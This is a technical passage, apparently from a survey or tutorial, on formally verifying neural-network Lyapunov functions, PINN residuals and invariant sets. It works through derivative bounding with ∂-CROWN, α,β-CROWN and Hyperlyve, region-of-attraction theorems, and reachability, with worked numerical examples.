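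This loosening makes a guaranteed answer possible. The exact satisfiability problem is undecidable when sine is among the allowed functions, so no algorithm can always answer it correctly. Gao and colleagues prove that the δ-version is decidable on a bounded region, although it is still NP-complete for formulas built from functions such as sine and the exponential, so the running time may grow exponentially in the worst case. They argue that little is lost in practice, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe.

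dReal can also output a logical proof of its answer, which *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) proposes checking in a separate theorem prover. Its weakness is speed on large networks. Li and colleagues report that SMT approaches typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that α,β-CROWN can handle many of the same formulas faster.

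## Enclosing the derivatives of a network

The gradient of a neural $V$ is built from the same weights as $V$ but is a more complicated function. Proving that $\nabla V(x)\cdot g(x)$ is negative on a box requires enclosing the gradient over the whole box. Bounding the Burgers residual requires enclosing three derivatives, $\hat u_t$, $\hat u_x$ and $\hat u_{xx}$.

To bound a derivative of the network $\hat u$, the program has to write out the formula for the derivative and enclose that. Differentiating the upper and lower bounds on $\hat u$ doesn't give a bound on $\hat u_x$, because a function can stay within narrow bounds and still have a steep slope. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within $[-0.01, 0.01]$, but its slope reaches 10.

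### What discrete time avoids

In discrete time the quantity to bound is the drop $V(x) - V(g(x))$, which contains no derivative. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues draw it as a computation graph made only of the controller, the dynamics and two copies of $V$. The graph is deep because one copy of $V$ takes the output of the dynamics as its input, and the dynamics take the output of the controller. The drop is also a small difference between two much larger numbers.

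Suppose the loop $\dot x = x - 2\tanh x$ advances in steps of 0.1, so that $g(x) = x + 0.1(x - 2\tanh x)$. For $x$ in $[0.5, 1]$ and $V = x^2/2$, $V$ drops by between 0.020 and 0.051 per step. The exact range of $V(x)$ is $[0.125, 0.5]$ and that of $V(g(x))$ is $[0.105, 0.449]$. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives $[-0.324, 0.395]$, which includes negative values and so cannot certify a decrease. Linear relaxations do much better because the coefficients of $x$ mostly cancel, but a shorter time step makes the drop smaller and leaves less room for error.

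In continuous time, the decrease condition replaces the subtraction with products of each component of $\nabla V$ and the corresponding component of the dynamics. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its verifier scales poorly with the number of state variables because linear relaxations of these products are loose.

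### The layer recursions

A fully connected network alternates linear maps with an activation function $\sigma$:

$$y^{(k)} = W^{(k)}z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(y^{(k)}), \qquad z^{(0)} = x,$$

for $k = 1, \dots, L-1$, and its output is $W^{(L)}z^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$. Write $p^{(k)}$ and $q^{(k)}$ for the first and second derivatives of $z^{(k)}$ with respect to one chosen input $x_i$. The chain rule gives

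$$p^{(k)} = \sigma'(y^{(k)}) \odot W^{(k)}p^{(k-1)},$$

$$q^{(k)} = \sigma''(y^{(k)}) \odot \big(W^{(k)}p^{(k-1)}\big)^2 + \sigma'(y^{(k)}) \odot W^{(k)}q^{(k-1)}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes the entrywise product of two vectors, and the square is also entrywise. The recursion starts from $p^{(0)} = e_i$, the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and from $q^{(0)} = 0$. The derivatives of the output are $W^{(L)}p^{(L-1)}$ and $W^{(L)}q^{(L-1)}$.

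Take the smallest network with two activations, $u(x) = \tanh(\tanh x)$, and write $s = \tanh x$. The recursions give

$$u' = \sigma'(s)\,\sigma'(x), \qquad u'' = \sigma''(s)\,\sigma'(x)^2 + \sigma'(s)\,\sigma''(x).$$

The recursions use matrix multiplications, entrywise products, and the functions $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ applied to values $y^{(k)}$ that the graph already contains. A program can therefore append the derivatives to the graph as extra nodes. A few more nodes at the end form $\nabla V\cdot g$ or $\hat u_t + \hat u\,\hat u_x - \nu\,\hat u_{xx}$, and the verifier treats the result like any other scalar function of the input. Linear steps introduce no error beyond rounding, and McCormick bounds handle the products, so bound propagation needs new rules only for $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$.

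### Why σ′ and σ″ need care

For tanh, which increases everywhere, the values at the two ends of an interval give its exact range. Code that carries this habit over to the derivatives is wrong. With $\sigma = \tanh$,

$$\sigma' = 1 - \tanh^2, \qquad \sigma'' = -2\tanh\,(1 - \tanh^2).$$

On $[0,1]$, $\sigma''$ is 0 at the left end and $-0.640$ at the right end, but it falls to $-0.770$ near $x = 0.659$, so $[-0.640, 0]$ is not an enclosure. A verifier that used this interval would certify $|\sigma''| \le 0.7$ on $[0,1]$, which fails for every $x$ between about 0.46 and 0.90. The correct rule evaluates the function at both endpoints and at any turning point inside the interval. The only turning point of $\sigma'$ is 0, and those of $\sigma''$ are $\pm 0.659$.

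Linear relaxations also depend on curvature, because chords and tangents swap sides when a function changes from convex to concave, as they do for tanh. The graph of $\sigma'$ is a bell with inflection points at $\pm 0.659$, which divide it into three regions, each either convex or concave. The graph of $\sigma''$ has inflection points at 0 and $\pm 1.146$, which divide it into four. Eiras and colleagues consider every combination of regions in which the two endpoints can lie, six for $\sigma'$ and ten for $\sigma''$. If both endpoints are in one region, they use a chord and a tangent. If the endpoints are in neighbouring regions, the bounding lines pass through an endpoint and touch the curve elsewhere, as for tanh itself on a range that straddles zero. If a whole region lies between the endpoints, there can be two valid lines on the same side, and Eiras and colleagues take a weighted average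 of the two.

On $[0,1]$, $\sigma''$ is convex, so the chord gives the upper bound $\sigma''(y) \le -0.640y$, and any tangent gives a valid lower bound. The tangent at 0.659 is flat and gives the exact minimum, $-0.770$, whereas the tangent at the midpoint 0.5 falls to $-1.009$ at $y = 1$.

A verifier could also build $\sigma'$ from operations it already supports, relaxing tanh, then the square, then the subtraction, instead of bounding it directly. The result would be sound but looser. On $[0,1]$, the chord gives the direct lower bound $\sigma'(y) \ge 1 - 0.580y$. No valid lower line is higher anywhere on the interval, because the chord touches the curve at both ends. The composed version, with tanh relaxed by its tangent at the midpoint, gives $0.948 - 0.599y$. Its minimum is 0.349, while the true minimum is 0.420. This loss occurs at every neuron, and later products enlarge it.

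Eiras and colleagues measured how much the choice of relaxation affects the bound for the Burgers network. With their own relaxations, $10^4$ seconds of computation gave an upper bound of 13.0 on the squared residual. Cruder relaxations, which used constant bounds whenever the function was not purely convex or concave over the range, gave a bound of 434 in the same time.

### ∂-CROWN, α,β-CROWN and TorchLean

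∂-CROWN, the method of Eiras and colleagues, bounds a network's derivatives without a full backward pass through the enlarged graph. It first runs ordinary CROWN on $\hat u$ and stores linear bounds on every $y^{(k)}$ in terms of the input. It then works backwards along the chain of derivatives, inserting the stored bounds on $y^{(k)}$ at each $\sigma'(y^{(k)})$ instead of continuing back through the $k$ layers below. Eiras and colleagues give the time for this hybrid pass as order $L$, compared with $L^2$ for full back-propagation.

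That figure assumes the stored bounds have already been computed. Eiras and colleagues find that the whole computation is of order $RL^2d^2$ for $L$ hidden layers of $d$ neurons and $R$ derivative terms, which is still quadratic in depth. For Burgers' equation, $R$ is 3. Substituting early also loses some tightness, because the stored lines were chosen to bound $y^{(k)}$, not the derivative that depends on it.

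The bet is that cheaper bounds allow more splitting. In the same $10^4$ seconds on the Burgers residual, the three methods compared as follows:

| Method | Splits completed | Upper bound on squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| LiRPA (full backward pass) | 19,000 | 178 |
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 13.0 |

The relaxations contributed at least as much to the improvement as the hybrid pass did, since ∂-CROWN with the crude relaxations reached only 434, which is worse than LiRPA's 178. Even 13.0 is a weak bound. The largest squared residual among a million random samples was 0.018, and closing most of that gap took a far longer run.

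α,β-CROWN follows the more general route. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues added operators for the Jacobian, the matrix of a function's first derivatives, so that the verifier can propagate bounds through $\nabla V\cdot g$ automatically. They also derived direct relaxations of $\sigma'$ for tanh and the sigmoid, after finding the composed versions too conservative. Both derivatives are bell-shaped, so one set of rules serves for both, and symmetry reduces the cases to three. They present Jacobian operators as new to neural network verifiers, although Eiras and colleagues had published relaxations of $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ for tanh a year earlier. The relaxations in the 2025 paper stop at $\sigma'$, which is enough for the gradient of a Lyapunov function but not for a second-order differential equation.

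Every method so far relies on the program's derivative formulas being correct, and *TorchLean* includes a machine-checked proof of this. It proves that back-propagation returns exactly the derivative of the function that a computation graph defines, provided the graph is well-formed and each elementary operation has a correct derivative rule. The theorem concerns real arithmetic, and ReLU needs an extra condition at zero, where it has no derivative. TorchLean also uses the same graph to compute interval and affine bounds, and has dedicated routines to bound the derivatives and residuals of PINNs. In its controller example, it takes $\nabla V$ from the proved differentiation code and bounds $\dot V$ over a region.

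The theorem removes a source of error but doesn't tighten any bound, because a correct derivative formula can still have a loose enclosure. Execution is also slow when every floating-point operation follows a formal definition. One refinement stage of the controller's training took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

### Why each derivative loosens the bounds

The network $u = \tanh(\tanh x)$ on $[0,1]$ is a small example of the loosening. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of $u$, $[0, 0.642]$, and of $u'$, $[0.247, 1]$, the latter because both factors of $u'$ decrease as $x$ grows. For $u''$ it gives $[-1.540, 0]$, while the true range is $[-1.036, 0]$, so the enclosure is nearly 50 percent too wide. The bound on the first term of $u''$ combines the minimum of $\sigma''(s)$, which occurs at $x = 0.79$, with the maximum of $\sigma'(x)^2$, which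 occurs at $x = 0$. The bound on the second term uses the minimum of $\sigma''(x)$, which occurs at a third point.

Larger networks repeat this at every neuron. A first derivative puts one product at each neuron, and a second derivative adds a square and two more products. With $y'$, $y''$ and $y'''$ for the derivatives of a neuron's input, the third derivative of its output is

$$\sigma'''(y)\,(y')^3 + 3\,\sigma''(y)\,y'\,y'' + \sigma'(y)\,y'''.$$

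The same quantities appear more often, and a relaxation that treats each occurrence separately gets looser with each one. The implementation can also discard useful structure. For example, ∂-CROWN relaxes the square in the recursion for $q^{(k)}$ as a chain of separate products, so it doesn't use the fact that a square is never negative.

Large weights magnify these errors. A neuron that computes $\tanh(20x)$ has the second derivative $400\,\sigma''(20x)$, so an error of 0.1 in the bound on $\sigma''$ becomes an error of 40. Networks that represent a steep front, as in the Burgers equation, need large slopes, so they tend to be hard to bound near the front, where the residual is also hard to control.

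Eiras and colleagues describe the residual as effectively a deeper version of the original network, and bounds from incomplete verifiers are known to degrade with depth. They expect the bounds to be even worse for equations of third or higher order, though they derived and tested bounds only up to second order. They propose tighter relaxations and smarter splitting as remedies.

### ReLU networks and the Dini derivative

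A ReLU network has no derivative where a neuron switches on or off. It divides the box into convex polytopes and is affine on each, so its gradient is constant within a polytope and jumps at the boundaries. Its second derivatives are zero inside every polytope, so the viscous term of its Burgers residual would vanish almost everywhere. The PINNs that Eiras and colleagues certify use tanh instead. A Lyapunov function needs only first derivatives, for which ReLU has an advantage.

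The jumps require a derivative that exists at every point. The upper Dini derivative of $V$ along the closed loop $\dot x = g(x)$ is

$$D^+V(x) = \limsup_{\delta\to0^+}\frac{V(x+\delta g(x))-V(x)}{\delta}.$$

$D^+V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes over a very short step in the direction of motion. Inside a piece, it equals $\nabla V\cdot g$. On a boundary, it uses the gradient of the piece that the step enters. For example, suppose $V$ has slope 1 to the left of $x = 1$ and slope 3 to the right, and the state moves at unit speed. At $x = 1$, $D^+V$ is $-1$ if the state moves left and 3 if it moves right.

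*Hyperlyve* builds a verifier on this structure. Its program lists every piece of a ReLU network $V$ by crossing from each piece to its neighbours. The neurons of the first layer cut the box into pieces, and each later layer cuts those pieces further. Each later piece lies within a single first-layer piece, so separate processor cores can work on different first-layer pieces without coordination.

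Within a piece, the program can check that $V$ is positive from its values at the corners alone, since a linear function on such a shape has its minimum at a corner. For the decrease condition, the program must show that $\nabla V\cdot g(x) < 0$. Because $\nabla V$ is a fixed vector on the piece, only the dynamics need to be relaxed. The program first computes a linear upper bound on a box around the piece. If this is inconclusive, it solves a small linear program to account for the piece's true shape, and then splits the box if necessary. The dynamics stay in their exact nonlinear form, whereas earlier methods based on listing pieces replaced them with piecewise-linear approximations.

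According to a theorem in *Hyperlyve*, checking the interiors of the pieces is enough. If $\nabla V\cdot g$ is negative inside every piece, then by continuity $D^+V \le 0$ on the boundaries, with equality possible. A trajectory that failed to converge would then have to circulate along boundaries at constant $V$. The proof rules this out on the grounds that such a path would have corners, which a trajectory of smooth dynamics cannot have.

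That argument works in the plane but not in three dimensions. If $V$ has a kink along a cube-shaped level set, a trajectory can circle smoothly within one face of the cube while $V$ decreases everywhere else nearby. But the program proves more than the theorem requires. Its bounds are strictly negative on whole pieces, including their boundaries, so $D^+V$ is also negative on the boundaries.

The researchers compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which took first and second place in the 2026 verification competition. They gave all three tools the same valid ReLU Lyapunov functions and a one-hour limit. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and α,β-CROWN also had a data-centre graphics processor.

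| System (number of state variables) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system (2) | 9.8 s | 5.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller (2) | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system (3) | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Robot arm with neural controller (4) | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143.2 s |
| Epidemic model (5) | 139.7 s | over 1 h | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model (7 to 10) | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2–3.3 s |

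The three perform similarly on easy problems, and Vibecheck does best on the Lorenz system. They differ most on the robot arm and on the epidemic models with more variables. Ten state variables is a lot for this field, but the network for the ten-variable model had only 107 pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and *Hyperlyve* includes a proof that checking either Lyapunov condition for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every instance.

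Hyperlyve also helps with training, because it returns a counterexample from every piece that violates a condition. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, all three verifiers found a first violation in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve had found 221 when it finished after 11.8 seconds. On a nearly valid candidate for the robot arm, Hyperlyve found the one remaining violation in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds and Vibecheck ran out of time. Training and certifying the robot arm's Lyapunov function from scratch took Hyperlyve 3,194 seconds, just within the hour, and none of the three rival training tools produced a usable certificate. One of those tools, Fossil, was faster than Hyperlyve on the epidemic models with three and four variables.

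The abstract's figure of over 150 times the speed of competing tools at listing pieces comes from comparing Hyperlyve with the slower of two rivals on one aircraft collision-avoidance network. Hyperlyve took 8.0 seconds and that rival took 1,212. The faster rival took 350 seconds, a ratio of 44. On three of the eight test networks, all with fewer than a thousand pieces, one of the rivals was faster than Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve's most impressive result is on a network with 6.4 million pieces in eight dimensions, which it listed in under 16 minutes while both rivals ran out of time.

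The program doesn't certify decrease at states within $10^{-6}$ of the origin in every coordinate, a much smaller gap than the $10^{-4}$ to $0.1$ that *Hyperlyve* lists for the rival training tools. It also proves decrease only on a given box, which trajectories may leave. For example, the polynomial system in the table has $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2$ on $[-10,10]^2$. At the corner $(10,10)$, $\dot x_1 = 90$, so the state leaves the box at once, and the decrease of $V$ inside the box doesn't determine where it goes next.

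## Lyapunov decrease, invariant sets and the region of attraction

Trajectories can leave the box on which a verifier proves decrease, so the stability theorems assume something about where trajectories go as well as about $V$.

A set $S$ is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in $S$ stays in $S$. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) defines it as the largest invariant set of such states, which is equivalent because every state along a converging trajectory is also the start of one. The region's exact shape can rarely be computed, so the practical goal is to find an inner approximation, which is an invariant set that provably lies inside the region.

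### The two theorems

Let $S$ be a forward invariant subset of a box $B$, with the equilibrium at the origin and in $S$. Let $V$ be continuous on $B$, with $V(0) = 0$ and $V(x) > 0$ at every other state of $B$. Suppose that for some $\kappa > 0$ and every $x \in S$,

$$V(g(x)) - V(x) \le -\kappa V(x) \quad \text{(discrete time)},$$

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot g(x) \le -\kappa V(x) \quad \text{(continuous time, with } V \text{ continuously differentiable)}.$$

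Then $S$ lies inside the region of attraction.

These are essentially the theorems that Li and colleagues state in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN. They assume without stating that $V$ is continuous and $S$ is bounded, although the last step of the proof uses both. Their continuous-time version also has a strict inequality, which cannot hold at the equilibrium.

The number $\kappa$ is a rate. In discrete time $V$ loses at least the fraction $\kappa$ of its value per step, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1. Since $S$ is invariant, the inequality applies again at the next state, and at the one after that. Chaining the steps gives

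$$V(x_n) \le (1-\kappa)^n\, V(x_0).$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ falls to about half a percent of its initial value after 50 steps. In continuous time, the derivative of $e^{\kappa t}V(x(t))$ is $e^{\kappa t}(\dot V + \kappa V)$, which is never positive, so $V(x(t)) \le e^{-\kappa t}V(x(0))$.

Convergence of $V$ to $0$ implies $x \to 0$. For any $r > 0$, the states of $B$ at distance $r$ or more from the origin form a closed, bounded set. $V$ is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a positive minimum $m$ there. Once $V$ drops below $m$, the state is within $r$ of the origin and stays there.

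This last step gives no convergence rate for the state, because $V$ might be very flat near the origin. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, prevent this by using a type of network called a PLNet, which by construction satisfies $\tfrac{\mu^2}{2}|x|^2 \le V(x) \le \tfrac{\nu^2}{2}|x|^2$ for chosen constants $\mu$ and $\nu$. Combined with a rate $\kappa$, these bounds give $|x_n| \le \tfrac{\nu}{\mu}(1-\kappa)^{n/2}|x_0|$. They also guarantee positivity, as Richards and colleagues' construction does.

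### What each premise contributes

If $V$ is positive away from the equilibrium, a value of $V$ near zero means that the state is near the equilibrium. Without positivity, the decrease condition can hold even when trajectories move away from the equilibrium. An example is $\dot x = x - x^3$ on $[-1,1]$, with the equilibrium at 0 and $V(x) = -x^2$. The interval is invariant because the velocity is zero at both ends. The decrease condition $\dot V \le -\kappa V$ holds for every $\kappa > 0$, because $\dot V = -2x^2(1-x^2)$ is never positive and $-\kappa V = \kappa x^2$ is never negative. But every trajectory that starts away from 0 converges to 1 or $-1$.

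If $V$ does not decrease along trajectories, a trajectory can circle the equilibrium forever. For example, the frictionless oscillator $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1$ keeps $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ constant. The unit disc is invariant and $V$ is positive away from the origin, but only the trajectory that starts at the origin converges to it.

By the argument from falling energy, strict decrease of $V$ on a closed, bounded invariant set is enough for convergence, even without a fixed rate. For example, $\dot x = -x^3$ with $V = x^2$ gives $\dot V = -2x^4 = -2x^2 V$. The factor $2x^2$ tends to zero at the origin, so this $V$ fails the rate condition for every positive $\kappa$, although every trajectory converges. The stricter rate condition also bounds how long convergence takes.

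### Decrease on a box is not enough

The invariance premise is the easiest one to overlook. Take

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2, \qquad V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$$

on the box $[-1,1]^2$. Differentiating and completing the square gives

$$\dot V = -2x_1^2 + 6x_1x_2 - 8x_2^2 = -\tfrac12 V - \tfrac32(x_1 - 2x_2)^2.$$

So $V$ falls at every state except the origin, at rate $\kappa = \tfrac12$. A verifier that checked only positivity and decrease would accept the whole box. But at $(1, 0.9)$, $x_1$ has velocity $-1 + 2.7 = 1.7$, so the trajectory leaves the box immediately and reaches $x_1 \approx 1.44$ before turning back. $V$ keeps falling along the way, from 4.24 at the start to about 2.99 at the turning point.

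This trajectory returns to the box after about 1.74 time units, but only because the same equations also hold outside it. Suppose we multiply the velocity by a factor that is 1 for $x_1 \le 1$, falls linearly to 0 at $x_1 = 1.2$, and stays 0 beyond that. The dynamics inside the box don't change, so every inequality the verifier proved is still true. But the trajectory from $(1,0.9)$ now approaches $x_1 = 1.2$ and never returns to the box.

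The usual remedy is to restrict the claim to a sublevel set that fits inside the box. The smallest value of $V$ is 1 on the faces $x_1 = \pm1$ and 4 on the faces $x_2 = \pm1$. $V$ would have to rise for a trajectory that starts with $V < 1$ to reach a face, so the set where $V < 1$ is invariant. This set is the largest sublevel set inside the box, an ellipse that covers 39 percent of the box's area.

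In discrete time a state can jump over the boundary of the verified box, so checking $V$ on the faces is not enough to prove that a sublevel set is invariant. Ledesma Martin and Pauli surround the verified box with a larger one that contains every possible next state, and compute the minimum $c^*$ of $V$ over the ring between the two boxes. A state in the verified box with $V$ below $c^*$ cannot land in the ring, because $V$ would have to rise. Every sublevel set $V < c$ with $c < c^*$ is therefore invariant if no part of it lies outside the larger box. Their proposition omits this condition. Their PLNets and convex networks satisfy it automatically because the sublevel sets are connected, but an ordinary network may fall below $c$ again outside the larger box. Intersecting the sublevel set with the verified box gives an invariant set even then.

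### The condition that box-based verifiers check

Proving that $V$ decreases on an entire box before looking for a sublevel set inside it wastes effort, and Li and colleagues warn that this approach is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. A corner of the box may contain a second equilibrium, or states where $V$ rises, that no trajectory from the sublevel set reaches. The corners can also make up most of the box. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues report that the region of attraction they found for a pole balanced on a moving cart filled less than 1 percent of the training box.

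The claim that matters concerns only the states in $S = \{x \in B : V(x) < \rho\}$, for some level $\rho$. To check it over the whole box, the tutorial rewrites "if $V(x) < \rho$, then ..." as an alternative that must hold at every $x$ in $B$:

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in B\big).$$

If the state is in the sublevel set, $V$ must decrease at the required rate and the next state must still be in the box. States outside the sublevel set need not meet either condition.

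The set $S$ is invariant. If $x$ is in $S$, then $V(x) < \rho$, so the alternative in brackets must hold. Hence $g(x)$ is in $B$ and $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) < \rho$, which puts $g(x)$ in $S$ again. The proof requires $g(x)$ to stay in the box because nothing about $V$ has been checked outside it. The set $S$ need not be a complete sublevel set, since the faces of the box may cut off parts of that sublevel set.

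The verifier splits the condition into clauses. With two state variables, $g(x) \in B$ is four inequalities, so there are five clauses, one for decrease and one for each side of the box, each with the alternative "or $V(x) \ge \rho$". The verifier bounds both alternatives of a clause and needs only one of them to hold throughout a sub-box. A sub-box far outside $S$ passes once the lower bound on $V$ reaches $\rho$, even if the other alternative fails there. Some sub-boxes along the level $V = \rho$ always contain states from both sides, and these pass only if the other alternative also holds slightly beyond $S$. If $\rho$ leaves no slack there, the verifier can keep splitting sub-boxes indefinitely.

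Engineers can add further requirements in the same way. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) want trajectories to converge without hitting an obstacle. In the part of the region where they rely on their neural $V$, they require for each state that $V$ drops by at least a fixed $\varepsilon$, the next state stays in the box, and the current state is clear of the obstacle.

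### Continuous time and the faces of the box

A continuous trajectory cannot jump, so it can leave the box only through a face. Li and colleagues' continuous-time condition therefore has one part for the interior and one for the faces. It uses two levels, $0 < c_1 < c_2$, where the inner level cuts out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium in which the decrease condition has no slack. At every $x$ in $B$,

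$$\nabla V(x)\cdot g(x) \le -\kappa V(x) \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) > c_2 \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) < c_1,$$

and at every $x$ on a face of $B$,

$$g(x)\cdot \vec n(x) \le 0 \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) > c_2,$$

where $\vec n(x)$ is the outward normal. For a box, the normal points along a coordinate axis. On the face where $x_i$ has its upper limit the test is simply $g_i(x) \le 0$, and on the opposite face it is $g_i(x) \ge 0$. Each face is itself a box with one coordinate fixed, so the verifier can bound $g_i$ on it directly.

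Under these conditions, the part of the box where $V \le c_2$ is forward invariant, and so is the part where $V \le c_1$. The exponential bound on $V$ implies that every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one within time $\ln(c_2/c_1)/\kappa$.

The face condition can enlarge the certified region considerably. In the example, the velocity always points inwards on the faces $x_2 = \pm1$, since $\dot x_2 = -x_2$. On the face $x_1 = 1$, the velocity $-1 + 3x_2$ points outwards only when $x_2 > \tfrac13$, and at those states $V = 1 + 4x_2^2$ exceeds $\tfrac{13}{9} \approx 1.44$. By symmetry, the same limit applies on the face $x_1 = -1$. So $c_2$ can be as high as $\tfrac{13}{9}$ instead of 1. The certified set is then an ellipse with its two tips cut off by the box, covering 52 percent of the box's area.

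With $c_2$ exactly $\tfrac{13}{9}$, a program that halves intervals would never finish near $x_2 = \tfrac13$, because there is no slack. With $c_2 = 1.4$, it finishes. On the piece of the face $x_1 = 1$ where $x_2$ lies in $[0.3, 0.4]$, the velocity ranges from $-0.1$ to $0.2$ and $V$ from 1.36 to 1.64, so neither negative velocity nor $V > 1.4$ holds on the whole piece. After one split, the half $[0.35, 0.4]$ passes because $V$ is at least 1.49. The other half fails and is split again. Both of its halves pass, $[0.3, 0.325]$ because the velocity is at most $-0.025$ and $[0.325, 0.35]$ because $V$ is at least 1.42. With $c_1 = 0.01$ and $\kappa = \tfrac12$, every trajectory from this region reaches the inner set within 10 time units.

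The same face test can establish invariance without any $V$. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) encloses the velocity on each face of a box and accepts the box if no velocity can point outwards. In the example, $[-1,1]\times[-\tfrac13,\tfrac13]$ passes and $[-1,1]^2$ doesn't. The paper applies the test to two vehicles with eight state variables in total, a leader steered by a neural network and a follower, using boxes in skewed coordinates that suit the dynamics better. Verifying one invariant set took 0.38 seconds, and verifying a nested family of 93 took about 40 seconds. Every trajectory that starts in the largest set converges to the smallest set rather than to an equilibrium point, because small bounded disturbances keep the vehicles from settling exactly.

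### One step against many

The decrease condition involves only the current state and the next one, but by induction its conclusion holds for all time. If one step from any state in $S$ leads back into $S$, then every later step also stays in $S$, so the verifier never has to compute long trajectories.

Reachability analysis instead starts from a set of initial states and repeatedly encloses the set of states that can follow at the next step. Each enclosure contains some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step propagates these along with the reachable ones, so the excess grows. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

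A map $g$ that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 percent shows how quickly box enclosures can grow. If we start from the box $[-1,1]^2$ and enclose the result in an upright box after every step, the exact image of each box is a tilted square, and the upright box around it is $0.9\sqrt2 \approx 1.27$ times as wide as the previous box. After eight steps the computed box extends to 6.9 in each direction, while the true set, upright again after a full turn, extends only to 0.43. The function $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ satisfies $V(g(x)) = 0.81\,V(x)$ at every state, which is the decrease condition with $\kappa = 0.19$, so checking one step is enough to cover all later steps.

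Zonotopes follow a rotation exactly, so they avoid this failure. But errors from activation functions compound when a network takes its own output as its next input. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured this on networks that predict the fill levels of two connected water tanks four seconds ahead, with a constant inflow. They ran each of three trained networks from 20 initial sets and compared the zonotope with the spread of 2,000 sampled trajectories.

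With three layers, the method worked reasonably well. The zonotope was 1.3 times the size of the sampled set at the start and 4.3 times after 33 steps. With eight layers, its median size passed $10^6$ after 11 steps and reached $2.9\cdot10^{37}$ after 30, while the sampled set shrank by more than four orders of magnitude. The zonotope exceeded a size of 1,000 in 41 of the 60 runs and stayed below 10 in the other 19.

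The program capped the number of noise symbols after every step to keep the computation manageable, and this cap may have caused the divergence. Raising the cap tenfold reduced the zonotope's size after 20 steps by a factor of about ten, but didn't change the median step at which the zonotope first became over 100 times larger than the sampled set. The divergence therefore comes mainly from the network's layers.

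Fingerhut and colleagues also designed and trained networks that are the difference of two increasing functions, and their enclosures stayed close to the sampled set. However, that comparison changes both the network and the bounding method at once. The tanks also suit this design unusually well, since raising the current levels always raises later ones. The experiment is good evidence that zonotope errors can explode in deep networks, but it doesn't show that all reachability methods fail over long horizons.

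One-step proofs also suffer from loose enclosures, but a verifier can split a sub-box and start again from exact bounds, so an error on one sub-box never becomes the input to another computation. However, a one-step proof requires finding a suitable $V$ first. Reachability needs no such function, and it bounds the state at each moment, which may be enough for a short manoeuvre. If a later enclosure fits entirely inside the initial set, the same bounds apply again from there, and the result extends to infinite time. This cannot happen if the enclosures keep growing.

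The induction still works if the disturbance is small enough. Suppose a disturbance can add up to $\nu$ to $V$ at each step, so that $V(x_{n+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_n) + \nu$. If $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, a state with $V \le \rho$ is followed by one with $V \le (1-\kappa)\rho + \nu \le \rho$, so the sublevel set remains invariant as long as the box condition also holds. Convergence to the equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, because the inequality only bounds $V$ by $\nu/\kappa$ in the limit, which is 0.2 for $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.02$.

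### Barrier functions and contraction metrics

The same enclosures can also verify barrier functions, which certify safety. A barrier function $h$ is non-negative exactly on a set of safe states and must satisfy $\nabla h(x)\cdot g(x) \ge -\alpha h(x)$ wherever $h(x) \ge 0$, for some $\alpha > 0$. This condition lets $h$ decrease along a trajectory, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero as $h$ does. It follows that $h(x(t)) \ge e^{-\alpha t}h(x(0))$, so a trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there. The trajectory need not converge to anything, and a system that never moves satisfies the condition for every $h$.

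A contraction metric defines a distance between trajectories of the same system that can vary with the state, and the certificate proves that this distance shrinks exponentially. The condition doesn't involve an equilibrium, so contraction is useful for a vehicle that has to follow a moving target. Like Lyapunov decrease, contraction on a box doesn't make the box invariant. For example, under $\dot x = 5 - x$, any two trajectories in $[-1,1]$ approach each other at rate 1, but both leave the interval on their way to 5. The distance between two trajectories is guaranteed to shrink only while they and a shortest path between them remain in the region. Convergence to a single equilibrium requires an invariant region with further geometric properties.

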